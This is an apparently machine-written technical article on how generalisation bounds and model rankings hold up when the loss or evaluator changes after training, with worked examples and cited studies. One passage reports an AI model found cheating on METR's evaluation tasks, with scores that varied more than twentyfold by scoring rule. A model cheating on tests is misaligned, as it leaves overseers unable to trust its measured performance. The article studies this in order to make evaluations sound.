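# Do generalisation bounds hold when the loss or evaluation metric changes after training?

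## What does a generalisation bound promise, and what must stay fixed?

A generalisation bound is a theorem, usually stating that, with high probability, a model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the cases already examined by no more than a given amount. Such bounds are the mathematical reason for trusting a test score. They assume that the scoring method stays the same, but in practice scoring methods change. Hospitals revise diagnostic criteria, regulators redefine terms, and AI developers swap one automated judge for another.

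American health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs, who then receive extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a product that ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. By some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like a good stand-in for health. The researchers then kept the same patients and software but judged the rankings against signs of uncontrolled illness. At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because unequal access to care means that the health system spends less on them. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats from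 the original study.

### Risk, measured risk and Hoeffding's bound

A model $h$ is any rule that turns an input $x$ into an output $h(x)$. For example, it might turn a medical record into a risk group or a bug report into a software patch. An evaluator $e$ is anything that scores the output, such as a formula, a test suite, a human rater or another model. The score for each output is its loss, $\ell_e(h(x),y)$, where $y$ is the true outcome or reference answer. Losses here run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The simplest evaluator gives 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one.

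The risk of a model is its expected loss over all the cases that a data distribution $P$ could produce:

$$R_{P,e}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell_e(h(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody can observe this number, since most of the cases have not happened. What a tester can compute is the measured risk, the average loss on $n$ actual cases:

$$\hat R_{n,e}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_e(h(x_i),y_i).$$

A related quantity, excess risk, is the model's risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class under consideration can achieve. All three quantities depend on the evaluator $e$, but textbooks usually leave it out of the notation because they fix the loss at the start and don't change it.

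Take one model, chosen before anyone draws the test cases. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality for averages of independent, bounded quantities, and applied to losses it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{P,e}(h)\;\le\;\hat R_{n,e}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the model has a measured risk of 8% on 10,000 independent test cases, and the tester wants 95% confidence, so $\delta=0.05$. The margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/20{,}000}\approx 0.0122$, or about 1.2 percentage points, so the tester can state that the true risk is at most 9.2%. A two-sided version, which also limits how far the true risk can lie below the measurement, has a margin of 1.36 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The 95% confidence means that if many testers drew fresh samples and did this calculation, at most one in twenty would state a limit below the true risk.

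The calculation fails if the developer used the same cases to choose the model. A developer might score a million models on those 10,000 cases and keep the best. Each model has up to a 5% chance of looking more than 1.2 points better than it is. On average, up to 50,000 models could therefore look that much too good, and picking the top scorer favours them. The remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every model in the class at once and so holds whichever one the developer chooses. Zhao (2026) proves such a guarantee for a finite class in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately and adding up the probabilities of failure. With a million models, the one-sided margin grows only from 1.2 points to about 2.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

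Models with adjustable real-valued weights form infinite classes, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count of models in the bound. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels on them. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is three. A class with finite VC dimension has uniform convergence given enough data, but Zhao notes that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative for modern deep networks, which often have far more parameters than training cases.

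This is why testers set aside a sample that they do not train on, and use the simpler bound for one fixed model. Reusing the sample gradually weakens this protection. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that developers often reuse their test data over many rounds of work, which leaks information from the test set into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

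### Where the loss enters the proof

The guarantee depends on four things staying put:

- The distribution. The measured cases and the future cases both come from $P$.
- The class of models. The developer fixes it, or fixes a single model, before looking at the sample.
- The loss. The same $\ell_e$ scores the sample and defines the risk.
- The independence of the sample. One case carries no information about which case comes next, and nobody selects cases according to how the model did on them.

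Theorists tend to keep the loss fixed even when they let almost everything else vary. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study systems that rewrite their own architecture, memory and learning rules. They still assume a fixed data distribution, independent training and validation samples, and a loss between 0 and 1 that is defined once at the start.

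The proof for one fixed model depends on the model, the cases and the evaluator only through the list of losses they produce. Suppose we choose the model $h$ and the evaluator $e$ before drawing the sample, and let $Z_i=\ell_e(h(x_i),y_i)$ be the loss on case $i$. The losses $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent because the cases are, and they lie between 0 and 1 because the loss function only takes values in that range. Each has mean $R_{P,e}(h)$ by the definition of risk. Hoeffding's inequality for independent bounded variables then gives the bound.

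If a new evaluator $e'$ replaces $e$, the new numbers $Z'_i=\ell_{e'}(h(x_i),y_i)$ have their own mean, $R_{P,e'}(h)$, and an inequality about the old numbers does not limit it. An evaluator that reversed every verdict would turn the measured 8% into 92% on the same cases and outputs. The risk under $e$ would still be at most 9.2%, with the same confidence, but the risk of interest would now be the one under $e'$.

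Ordinary revisions to an evaluator's criteria can change which model is best, though evaluators seldom reverse their criteria entirely. In an invented example, two cancer-screening models are each tested on 10,000 patients. One evaluator treats all errors alike, while the other gives a missed cancer a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.05.

| Model | Missed cancers | False alarms | Measured risk, errors equal | Measured risk, errors weighted |
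|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 200 | 600 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| $g$ | 50 | 950 | 10.0% | 0.98% |

Model $h$ has the lowest risk when all errors count equally, but not when they are weighted differently. Under the weighted loss, its measured risk falls from 8% to 2.3%, which could look like an improvement to someone who misses the change of scale. Its excess risk rises, because a different model now has the lowest risk.

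The equal weighting in the first column is also a choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of criminal sentencing, where maximising plain accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. According to *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), changing the metric often leads to the selection of a different classifier. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* notes that it is not hard to construct data for which two respectable criteria produce dividing lines at right angles to each other. It also describes a common routine in which a practitioner fits a model by one criterion, reports its performance by another and uses it under yet another. In many projects, then, the evaluator changes even before deployment.

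### Changed data and changed scoring

Most theory about changing conditions concerns the data. Write $Q$ for the distribution at deployment. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a lender trained a model when 30% of applicants had high incomes, and now 45% do, but nothing else about either income group has changed. The distance is then 0.15. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and the evaluator is unchanged, any model's risk can differ between $P$ and $Q$ by at most this distance.

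The lender's case is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes it happening gradually, as wages rise and an old link between income and credit rating stops holding. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, after a sudden economic downturn, applicants with the same income and debts may default more often than before.

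The evaluator can change while the applicants and their behaviour stay the same. Suppose the lender used to count a loan as bad after 90 days without payment and now counts it as bad after 30. The same people borrow and repay on the same dates, and the model gives them the same scores, yet its risk changes. If $P$ and $Q$ describe applicants and their payments, the total variation distance between them is zero, so a monitoring system that tracked only those data would detect no change.

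One can treat a change in scoring as a kind of concept shift by making the verdict "bad loan" part of the data. Castro and colleagues do something close to this for medical images. They use the term annotation shift for cases where two hospitals would label the same scan differently, perhaps because their grading scales differ or because one employs senior radiologists and the other trainees, and they match it roughly to concept shift. This is mathematically valid, but it hides a practical difference. Old cases may no longer be a guide to new ones when the world changes, but if only the scoring changes, they are still usable and someone can score them again. Castro and colleagues propose roughly this remedy, though they call it tedious. Concept shift is also a poor description of some scoring changes, such as new weights on missed cancers and false alarms, which leave every label as it was.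 Zhao's table of distribution shifts has five entries, none of which is a changed loss, and the same loss function applies in every environment.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the effect of changing the evaluator and little else. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real software issues, and automated tests decide whether a model's patch has fixed each one. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already adopted. Even after an adjustment for that, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under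 the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The study covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects and models released up to late 2025, and the models could not revise their work after criticism, so the gap could differ in other settings. But a gap of 24 points is about twenty times the sampling margin in the worked example above, and a larger test set would not close it.

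### Who changes the evaluator, and when

How much of the guarantee survives depends on how the new evaluator came about.

Sometimes the tester can list the possible evaluators before drawing the sample. A hospital might know that it will count a missed cancer as ten, twenty or fifty times as bad as a false alarm, but not yet know which. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) defines generalisation error to cover every loss in a named list simultaneously. Covering the whole list widens the margin only slightly, for the same reason that searching among models did. For one fixed model, 10,000 cases and 20 listed evaluators, a margin of about 1.7 points covers all 20 at 95% confidence. The hospital can then choose any evaluator on its list, even after seeing the results.

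More often the change comes from outside and nobody listed it beforehand, as when a medical society redefines a disease or a court reinterprets a rule. The old bound does not cover the new evaluator, and bounds that add a term for the change need some information about how far apart the two evaluators are. If the people who wrote the new rule did not consult the test sample, the rule is independent of it, and a tester who kept the sample and the model's outputs can rescore the outputs and apply Hoeffding's bound again. But the tester can say nothing about performance under the new rule before it is written. A change may also be only partly external. METR remarks that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code.

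The problem is much worse when the system or organisation being measured chooses the new evaluator. Suppose a company reviews its model's 800 failures on the 10,000 cases, decides that 300 were acceptable answers, and changes the scoring rule to match, without checking the 9,200 passes for mistakes. Measured risk falls from 8% to 5%. The margin of 1.2 points no longer applies, because the company wrote the new rule after looking at the sample. This is the same error as choosing a model on its own test data. If the new rule only makes exceptions for particular items, it will not improve the model's score on new cases. An agent that modifies itself raises a similar worry, because the criterion it uses to approve its own changes may not agree with the loss, as Wang and colleagues stress.

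If the company had to choose from a list drawn up beforehand, the statistical problem would be fixed, and the 1.7-point margin would hold for whichever of the 20 evaluators it picked. But the company could still pick the most lenient one, and no amount of data would correct for that choice, even though the bound would be valid.

Such a choice can change the result greatly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same test software. METR's headline measure, the time horizon, is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Research & Development World, a trade publication, reported that counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave about 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR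 chose the rule here, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. A developer free to choose the rule could have multiplied its result by more than twenty without changing the model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

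## What can still be guaranteed after the loss changes?

Suppose we measure a model's risk with evaluator $e$ on data from $P$, then want to know its risk under a new evaluator $e'$ on data from $Q$. The old measurement still bounds the new risk if we can bound how much the data distribution and the evaluator have changed. An upper bound on one model's risk is the easiest guarantee to carry over. Guarantees that the model is close to the best in its class, or better than a particular alternative, are harder to keep because the new evaluator can raise one model's risk while lowering another's.

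### A ceiling on one model's risk

The derivation changes one thing at a time. Keep the new data and go back to the old evaluator. Risk is an average of losses, so

$$R_{Q,e'}(h)=R_{Q,e}(h)+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{e'}-\ell_e]\;\le\;R_{Q,e}(h)+\mathbb{E}_Q|\ell_{e'}-\ell_e|,$$

where both losses refer to the same output $h(x)$ and the same $y$. The last term is the evaluator gap, the average absolute difference between the losses that the two evaluators give. Now keep the old evaluator and go back to the old data. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, this changes the risk by at most the total variation distance, so $R_{Q,e}(h)\le R_{P,e}(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Substituting gives

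$$R_{Q,e'}(h)\;\le\;R_{P,e}(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\mathbb{E}_Q|\ell_{e'}-\ell_e|.$$

The model failed 8% of 10,000 test cases. Adding Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 points gives a risk of at most 9.2% under the old conditions. If the data shift has a total variation distance of 0.05 and the two evaluators disagree on 3% of pass/fail verdicts, the bound rises to 9.2 + 5 + 3 = 17.2%.

These figures alone do not justify a lower ceiling, because the risk could be exactly 17.2%. That would happen if the old risk were 9.2%, the shift swapped cases that the model gets right for cases that it gets wrong in 5% of the distribution, and the new evaluator failed another 3% that the old one passed. The bound is usually looser than this, because some changes help the model. For the cancer-screening model $h$ in the earlier table, the new weights reduced the measured risk from 8% to 2.3%, but the evaluator gap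 was 5.7 points, so the bound would have allowed a rise to 13.7%. Averaging the signed differences would give the exact change in risk, but a bound is unnecessary if that change is known.

The 3% also has to be measured. If the tester scored 1,000 outputs with both evaluators and found 30 disagreements, Hoeffding's bound with 97.5% confidence shows only that the gap is below 7.3%. For pass/fail verdicts, an exact binomial calculation lowers this limit to about 4.3%. The other 2.5% of the permitted chance of error is used for the original measurement, so its margin grows from 1.2 to 1.4 points.

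Often the tester can score only the old cases with both losses, which measures the gap between the losses under $P$, but the bound requires the gap under $Q$. The gap is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can be at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ larger under $Q$ than under $P$. If we add $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ to account for this, the total variation distance appears twice in the bound, which rises to 22.2%.

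The second allowance is avoidable, however. Changing the evaluator first, on the old data, and then moving the new loss from $P$ to $Q$ gives

$$R_{Q,e'}(h)\;\le\;R_{P,e'}(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;R_{P,e}(h)+\mathbb{E}_P|\ell_{e'}-\ell_e|+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

which is 17.2% again. A case that arrives with the data shift can have a loss of at most 1 under the new evaluator, and the 22.2% figure in effect charges for it twice. The shortcut works because total variation covers every loss between 0 and 1. If the tester's allowance for the data shift applied only to the old loss, the gap would need an allowance of its own.

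Research on domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data unlike its training data, has a bound of the same form. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) bounds the error on the new data by the sum of three terms: the error on the old data, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the average distance between the old and new labelling rules, taken over the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller value. In that theorem, the loss stays fixed and the labels change. The additive bound above adapts the same reasoning to a changed evaluator and requires only the triangle inequality.

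### Near-optimality and the ranking of two models

Developers usually want more than a ceiling. They train a model in the hope that it is nearly as good as any in its class. Suppose the data stay the same and the two evaluators' losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every case and every possible output. Let $\hat h$ be a trained model whose excess risk under the old evaluator is at most $\alpha$, and let $g$ be the best model under the new evaluator. Then

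$$R_{e'}(\hat h)\;\le\;R_e(\hat h)+\varepsilon\;\le\;R_e(g)+\alpha+\varepsilon\;\le\;R_{e'}(g)+\alpha+2\varepsilon.$$

Each outer inequality changes the evaluator for one model, which adds $\varepsilon$ to the bound. The middle one holds because, under the old evaluator, $\hat h$ was at most $\alpha$ worse than any model in the class, including $g$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, a model within 4 points of the best under the old evaluator could be up to 10 points from the best under the new one.

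The same doubling appears when two particular models compete. The change in the difference between their risks is

$$\big[R_{e'}(h)-R_e(h)\big]-\big[R_{e'}(g)-R_e(g)\big].$$

Each bracket lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the difference can change by at most $2\varepsilon$. A lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ therefore remains after the evaluator changes, but a smaller lead may not.

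For instance, suppose one model writes short summaries with an average loss of 0.08 and another writes long ones with an average loss of 0.10. A new judge raises the loss of every short summary by 0.03 and lowers the loss of every long one by 0.03. (This assumes that every long summary had a loss of at least 0.03, so that it could fall that far.) The averages become 0.11 and 0.07. No single loss changed by more than 0.03, but the first model went from 0.02 ahead to 0.04 behind.

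*MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026), a technical report on an AI architecture with a managed memory, proves these results directly for a changed evaluator. The system must decide whether to overwrite a stored record, and the evaluator estimates the future loss from each choice. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true loss, the estimated risk of any one choice is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the estimated difference between two choices by at most $2\varepsilon$. The true risk of the option with the lowest estimated risk can exceed the lowest available by up to twice the sum of the data-shift error, the evaluator error and the error in estimating risk. In the running example, the data shift and the evaluator gap add 8 points to a ceiling on risk, but would add 16 to the bound on excess risk if the 3-point gap held for every model in the class. The theorems hold only if these error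 limits do, and Zou and Donz had not trained or tested the component to which the theorems apply.

Limiting how much the old and new losses can differ on each output doesn't help with pass/fail evaluators, because their verdicts either agree or differ by 1. The proofs still work with the average difference on each model's outputs. The error in comparing two models is then at most the sum of their average differences, so the tester has to know both. An average difference of 3% on one model's outputs is no evidence about the difference for a rival that writes in a different style. Showing that a model is near-optimal requires comparing it with the best model under the new evaluator. Nobody may have identified that model, so in practice the limit has to cover the whole class.

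Rankings do reverse in real evaluations when the metric changes. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) tested models that predict how cells respond to drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures. The contest's official scoring weights were not yet available, so the paper first used a reasonable substitute, under which a simple linear model looked strongest. Under the official weights, the ranking reversed almost entirely. The official metric puts most of its weight on the genes that a compound affects, so it rewards models that capture the response specific to that compound.

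Even rewording the instructions to an AI judge can change how models rank. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording changed models' rank positions in 43.3% of prompt comparisons on SQuAD v2, a question-answering benchmark, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third place. Rewording changed no positions on MTBench, a dialogue benchmark, which is perhaps surprising because judging dialogue is more subjective. Each ranking used 100 items, averaged over three separate batches, so a few verdicts could change the order of closely matched models.

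The order of models can also stay the same when their scores change. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites from audio and video, replaced its main AI judge with two others on 300 items from six models. One replacement moved scores by 5.16 points on average and the other by 2.09, but the top model stayed first under both. The judge that moved scores more produced a rank correlation that corresponds to one swapped pair out of fifteen, and the other left the order unchanged. One would expect this if a new judge raises or lowers all models' scores by similar amounts, because a common change cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The factor of two is a worst case that occurs only when the new judge shifts the competing models' scores differently.

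### Scoring the stored outputs again

A tester who kept the model's outputs can avoid transfer bounds by rescoring the outputs with the new evaluator and applying Hoeffding's bound again, provided that the results on the sample did not influence the new evaluator. If the model fails 10.5% of the 10,000 cases under the new evaluator, its risk under $P$ is at most 11.7%, with no term for the evaluator gap. A data shift of 5 points would raise this bound to 16.7%. If the outputs came from a random sample of deployment cases, the tester could drop the data-shift term too.

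The stored record must also contain whatever the new evaluator examines. A hospital that saved only diagnoses cannot rescore the explanations that went with them. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of evaluation methods, separates changes that leave the predictions unchanged, such as revised reference answers, from changes that require new model outputs. Its examples include TACREV, a corrected version of a benchmark for extracting relations from text. TACREV's main results come from rescoring models' released predictions against the corrected answers. It reports results for retrained models separately.

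That separation matters because rescoring does not change what the model learned. Training minimised the old loss, and a good score under the new loss does not show that the model is near the best available. The cancer-screening model $h$ had a low measured risk under the new weights but still did worse than $g$. A third model, trained from the start to avoid missed cancers, might do better than both, but it has no stored outputs to rescore.

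If the developer chose from a fixed list of candidates, rescoring the whole list on the new loss recovers some of this. With a million candidates and 10,000 cases, every rescored risk is within about 3 points of the true risk, at 95% confidence for the whole list. The candidate with the lowest rescored risk is therefore within about 6 points of the best on the list. This guarantee doesn't cover a network trained afresh on the new loss, because that network wouldn't be on the list.

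Rescoring can be an easier way to settle a ranking than a transfer bound. The tester subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each case and averages the differences. A bound that Zou and Donz derive from Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 2.7 points for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. The 1.3-point difference between the two cancer-screening models falls within this margin, but the bound does not account for how rarely their losses differ by much. An interval based on the observed variance would easily separate the two models.

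### When nothing connects the two evaluators

The results so far require knowing either how far the new evaluator is from the old one or how it rates actual outputs. Without either, the old scores do not show which of two options is better under the new evaluator. Zou and Donz point this out for their evaluator, and they use a similar pair of cases to show that the present cost of a choice does not determine its future risk.

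Take two actions, $a$ and $b$. The old evaluator gives $a$ a loss of 0.1 and $b$ a loss of 0.3, every time. Consider two possible new evaluators:

| | Old loss | New loss, case 1 | New loss, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action $b$ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Action $a$ is better in case 1 and action $b$ in case 2, but the old scores are identical in both. Any deterministic method that uses only those scores must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help much, because a method that picks $a$ with probability $p$ has an expected excess loss of $1-p$ in case 1 and $p$ in case 2, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. Collecting more old scores would not change this, because they would also be identical in both cases.

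The result assumes that nothing is known about how the two evaluators are related. If their losses can differ by at most $\varepsilon=0.03$, both cases in the table are impossible, and the change can reduce the old lead of 0.2 by at most $2\varepsilon=0.06$. Scoring a sample with both evaluators also gives information about how they are related, as in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed automated tests. The old evaluator's records don't contain this information, so the people who replace the evaluator have to provide it.

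Known error rates are another, more exact link. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) studies learning from labels that a random process has altered, and shows that one can carry a loss over from the clean labels to the altered ones exactly when the alteration has a linear inverse. This also applies to a new evaluator if the old labels are a noisy version of the new ones.

Suppose the old raters reversed the correct yes/no answer 10% of the time, at random. A model that is wrong on 8% of cases by the correct answers would appear wrong on 16.4% by the raters' answers. To undo this, the tester replaces a loss of 0 with −0.125 and a loss of 1 with 1.125. The average is then

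$$0.836\times(-0.125)+0.164\times 1.125=0.08,$$

which recovers the 8% without any new labels. The losses now span 1.25 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 points to 1.5. The correction needs accurate error rates and raters whose mistakes do not depend on the model's answer. If the raters had reversed the answer half the time, no inverse would exist, as their labels would be coin tosses, and the tester would be back in the position of the table above.

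### Treating a new evaluator as new labels

If a change of evaluator were always equivalent to a change of labels, the large literature on distribution shift would cover it. The most general recent result of this kind comes from Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. They combine changes in the inputs and changes in the labels in one bound:

$$R_{Q,e}(h)\;\le\;R_{P,e}(h)+L_h L'_e\,S_{\mathrm{cov}}+L_e\,S_{\mathrm{cpt}}.$$

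$S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures the shift in inputs by optimal transport, which is roughly the smallest total distance that probability must move to turn the old input distribution into the new one. A small extra penalty makes the optimal plan for moving it unique. This plan pairs old inputs with new ones, mostly close neighbours, and $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ is the average distance between the labels in each pair.

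The three constants come from Lipschitz conditions, which limit how much an output can change when its input changes. $L_h$ applies to the model, $L'_e$ to the loss as the model's output changes, and $L_e$ to the loss as the label changes. For absolute error, both loss constants are 1. For cross-entropy, a common training loss, they can be large. If the model's probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, $L'_e$ is 100 and $L_e$ is about 4.6, so the bound multiplies any shift in inputs by 100 times $L_h$.

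Chen and Xia tested the bound with absolute error. Across 120 enzyme families, the estimated bound stayed just above the test error and tracked it closely. On PACS, a set of images in different visual styles, the bound was looser but still followed the trend in the error. The Lipschitz constants of large networks are hard to calculate, so for images they applied the theory only to the final layer. They used the same loss before and after the shift throughout, so their bound can cover a new evaluator only if its judgements are treated as new labels.

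This works well for some changes. Suppose the lender's switch from a 90-day to a 30-day rule relabels 4% of loans while the applicants stay the same. With the small penalty set to zero, $S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 0 and $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ is 0.04, so the risk under absolute error rises by at most 4 percentage points. The evaluator gap gives the same limit.

New weights on errors, such as the lighter penalty for false alarms in cancer screening, are harder to handle with this bound because they leave every label unchanged. Both shift terms are therefore zero, and the bound correctly shows that the risk under the old loss is unchanged but gives no information about the risk under the new loss.

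The general theorem can still be applied if the "label" of a case is defined as the list of losses that the evaluator would give to each possible output. A new evaluator then produces new labels, and the theorem permits labels of this kind. For a patient without cancer, the list changes from 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm to 0.05 and 0, a distance of 0.95. For a patient with cancer, it stays the same. If 500 of the 10,000 patients have cancer, the average distance is about 0.90, and the bound allows the risk to rise by 90 points. The evaluator gap for model $h$ is only 5.7 points, because it counts only the outputs that $h$ gave, and $h$ raised a false alarm for just 600 patients. The bound is larger because the list has to allow for every output that a model might give.

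The device can also remove the guarantee that one can estimate the shift from samples. Chen and Xia prove that guarantee for labels in a bounded part of finite-dimensional Euclidean space. A label that lists two losses meets this condition, but one that lists a loss for every possible essay or computer program does not.

Chen and Xia show that earlier measures of label change break down when the new data contain inputs that never occurred in the old data, because nothing determines how the old process would have labelled them. This problem need not arise when an evaluation rule changes, because the old rule may still be available to apply to new inputs. For example, a lender that replaces a 90-day rule with a 30-day rule can, if it still has the old one, apply both to new applicants and measure the gap between their verdicts directly.

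## When do small changes to the evaluator cause only small changes in risk?

To find the evaluator gap in the additive bound, a tester has to score outputs with both evaluators. Sometimes it is easier to see how far the evaluator itself has moved, for instance when a rubric's weight on accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.45. Turning that into a statement about risk takes a Lipschitz condition on the evaluator:

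$$|\ell_e(z)-\ell_{e'}(z)|\;\le\;L\,d(e,e')\qquad\text{for every } z=(h(x),y).$$

Here $z$ is an output together with its reference answer, $d(e,e')$ is a distance between the two evaluators, and $L$ is a constant. Averaging over any data distribution $Q$ gives

$$|R_{Q,e'}(h)-R_{Q,e}(h)|\;\le\;L\,d(e,e').$$

The evaluator gap is then at most $L\,d(e,e')$ for every model and every distribution. If $L\,d(e,e')$ is small, the results on near-optimality and rankings apply with $\varepsilon=L\,d(e,e')$.

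Changes to rubric weights are the easiest case. Suppose a grader gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1 for each of accuracy, clarity and safety, and averages them with weights 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the weights change to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the total loss changes by 0.05 times the difference between the safety loss and the accuracy loss, so by at most 0.05. This limit can be calculated without scoring any answers. If $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights (0.10 here), then $L=\tfrac12$, because the weights always add up to 1.

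For a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, $d$ could be the distance between two versions' parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the output, $L$ is the largest possible norm of the feature vector. Deep networks have no such simple formula for $L$, and their worst-case values are usually far too large to be useful. For a pass mark, $d$ would be the change in the mark, but no finite $L$ exists.

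Only the product of $L$ and $d$ matters, since doubling every distance halves the constant. One could define $d$ as the largest difference between the two losses, which makes $L=1$ for any pair of evaluators, but finding $d$ would then require scoring every possible output. The condition is useful when one can calculate $d$ from the evaluator's settings.

Most Lipschitz conditions in learning theory, including one of those in Chen and Xia's bound, limit how much the loss value changes when the prediction changes: $|\ell(a,y)-\ell(b,y)|\le L|a-b|$. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) combines this with a Lipschitz constant $W$ for the model and shows that, with the loss function fixed, moving one input by a distance $r$ changes a certain risk by at most $\tfrac12LWr$.

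Neither condition implies the other. With predictions and labels between 0 and 1, the absolute error $|a-y|$ and its reverse $1-|a-y|$ both change slowly as the prediction changes, but a perfect prediction has a loss of 0 under the first and 1 under the second. A weighted classification error jumps when a prediction goes from right to wrong, but changing the weight from $w$ to $w'$ changes the error by at most $|w-w'|$.

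### Many small updates

Evaluators seldom change only once. Let $e_0$ be the evaluator at certification and $e_1,\dots,e_T$ its later versions. The triangle inequality gives

$$|R_{P,e_T}(h)-R_{P,e_0}(h)|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}|R_{P,e_t}(h)-R_{P,e_{t-1}}(h)|\;\le\;L\sum_{t=1}^{T}d(e_{t-1},e_t).$$

With $L=2$ and steps of 0.005, one update changes the risk by at most 1 percentage point, and twenty change it by at most 20 points. For the model with a ceiling of 9.2%, the ceiling rises to 10.2% after the first update and 29.2% after the twentieth. After 91 updates, which take less than two years at one a week, the ceiling passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

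Limiting each update to 0.005 therefore puts no fixed limit on the total change. An organisation can also require the current evaluator to stay within 0.02 of the original. Only this second rule protects the original certificate, because it keeps the risk within 4 points of the certified risk however many updates there are.

The sum can also be much too pessimistic. If ten updates raise a weight and the next ten lower it back, the evaluator and the risk return to where they started, although the sum allows a change of 20 points. Calculating $d(e_0,e_T)$ directly is better whenever the original settings are still on file. Steps in random directions partly cancel. If each of the twenty updates were equally likely to raise or lower a single setting, the typical distance would be about 0.022, which allows the risk to change by up to 4.5 points. However, real updates often have a consistent direction,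 and someone could choose that direction to lower the reported risk.

### The drift rate

A result about changing data looks more generous, because it divides the total movement by the number of steps. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, considers a system that learns for $T$ steps while the data distribution moves, partly because of what the system does. A recommender, for example, changes its users' tastes. At each step the current model $f_t$ receives one case from the current distribution. The question is how well the average loss on these cases predicts the average risk of the same models one step later, each under the next distribution. The expected error is of order

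$$T^{-1/2}+\frac{C_T}{T},\qquad C_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t+\alpha\kappa_t).$$

In the drift budget $C_T$, $d_t$ is how far the distribution would have moved at step $t$ if the system had done nothing, $\kappa_t$ is a first-order estimate of the extra movement caused by the system's action, and $\alpha$ is a constant that puts the two on the same scale. Zaichyk measures movement by the Fisher–Rao distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two distributions. A stretch of path counts as longer when data would more easily distinguish its two ends.

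The proof has two steps. First, the observed losses differ from their risks by sampling noise, which averages out at the rate $T^{-1/2}$. Second, moving each model to the next distribution changes its risk by at most a constant $L_p$ times the distance moved, plus a second-order remainder. Averaged over all steps, these changes add $L_pC_T/T$ and a remainder that is small if the system's actions are small. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 steps, the noise term is at most 0.0125. $L_p$ can be taken as ½, so a drift budget of $C_T = 50$ adds only 0.0025.

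Zaichyk also proves a lower bound of the same order for a particular subclass of these processes, so no proof could remove the drift term for the class as a whole. In the construction, the distribution moves back and forth while the model changes in step with it, so that each movement raises the current model's risk. If the model stayed fixed, the changes in its risk from step to step would form a telescoping sum, and drift could add at most $1/T$ to the error. A second lower bound shows that, for some processes, no method can use the record of results to estimate the one-step-ahead risk with an error below the order of $C_T/T$, because different paths produce almost the same record.

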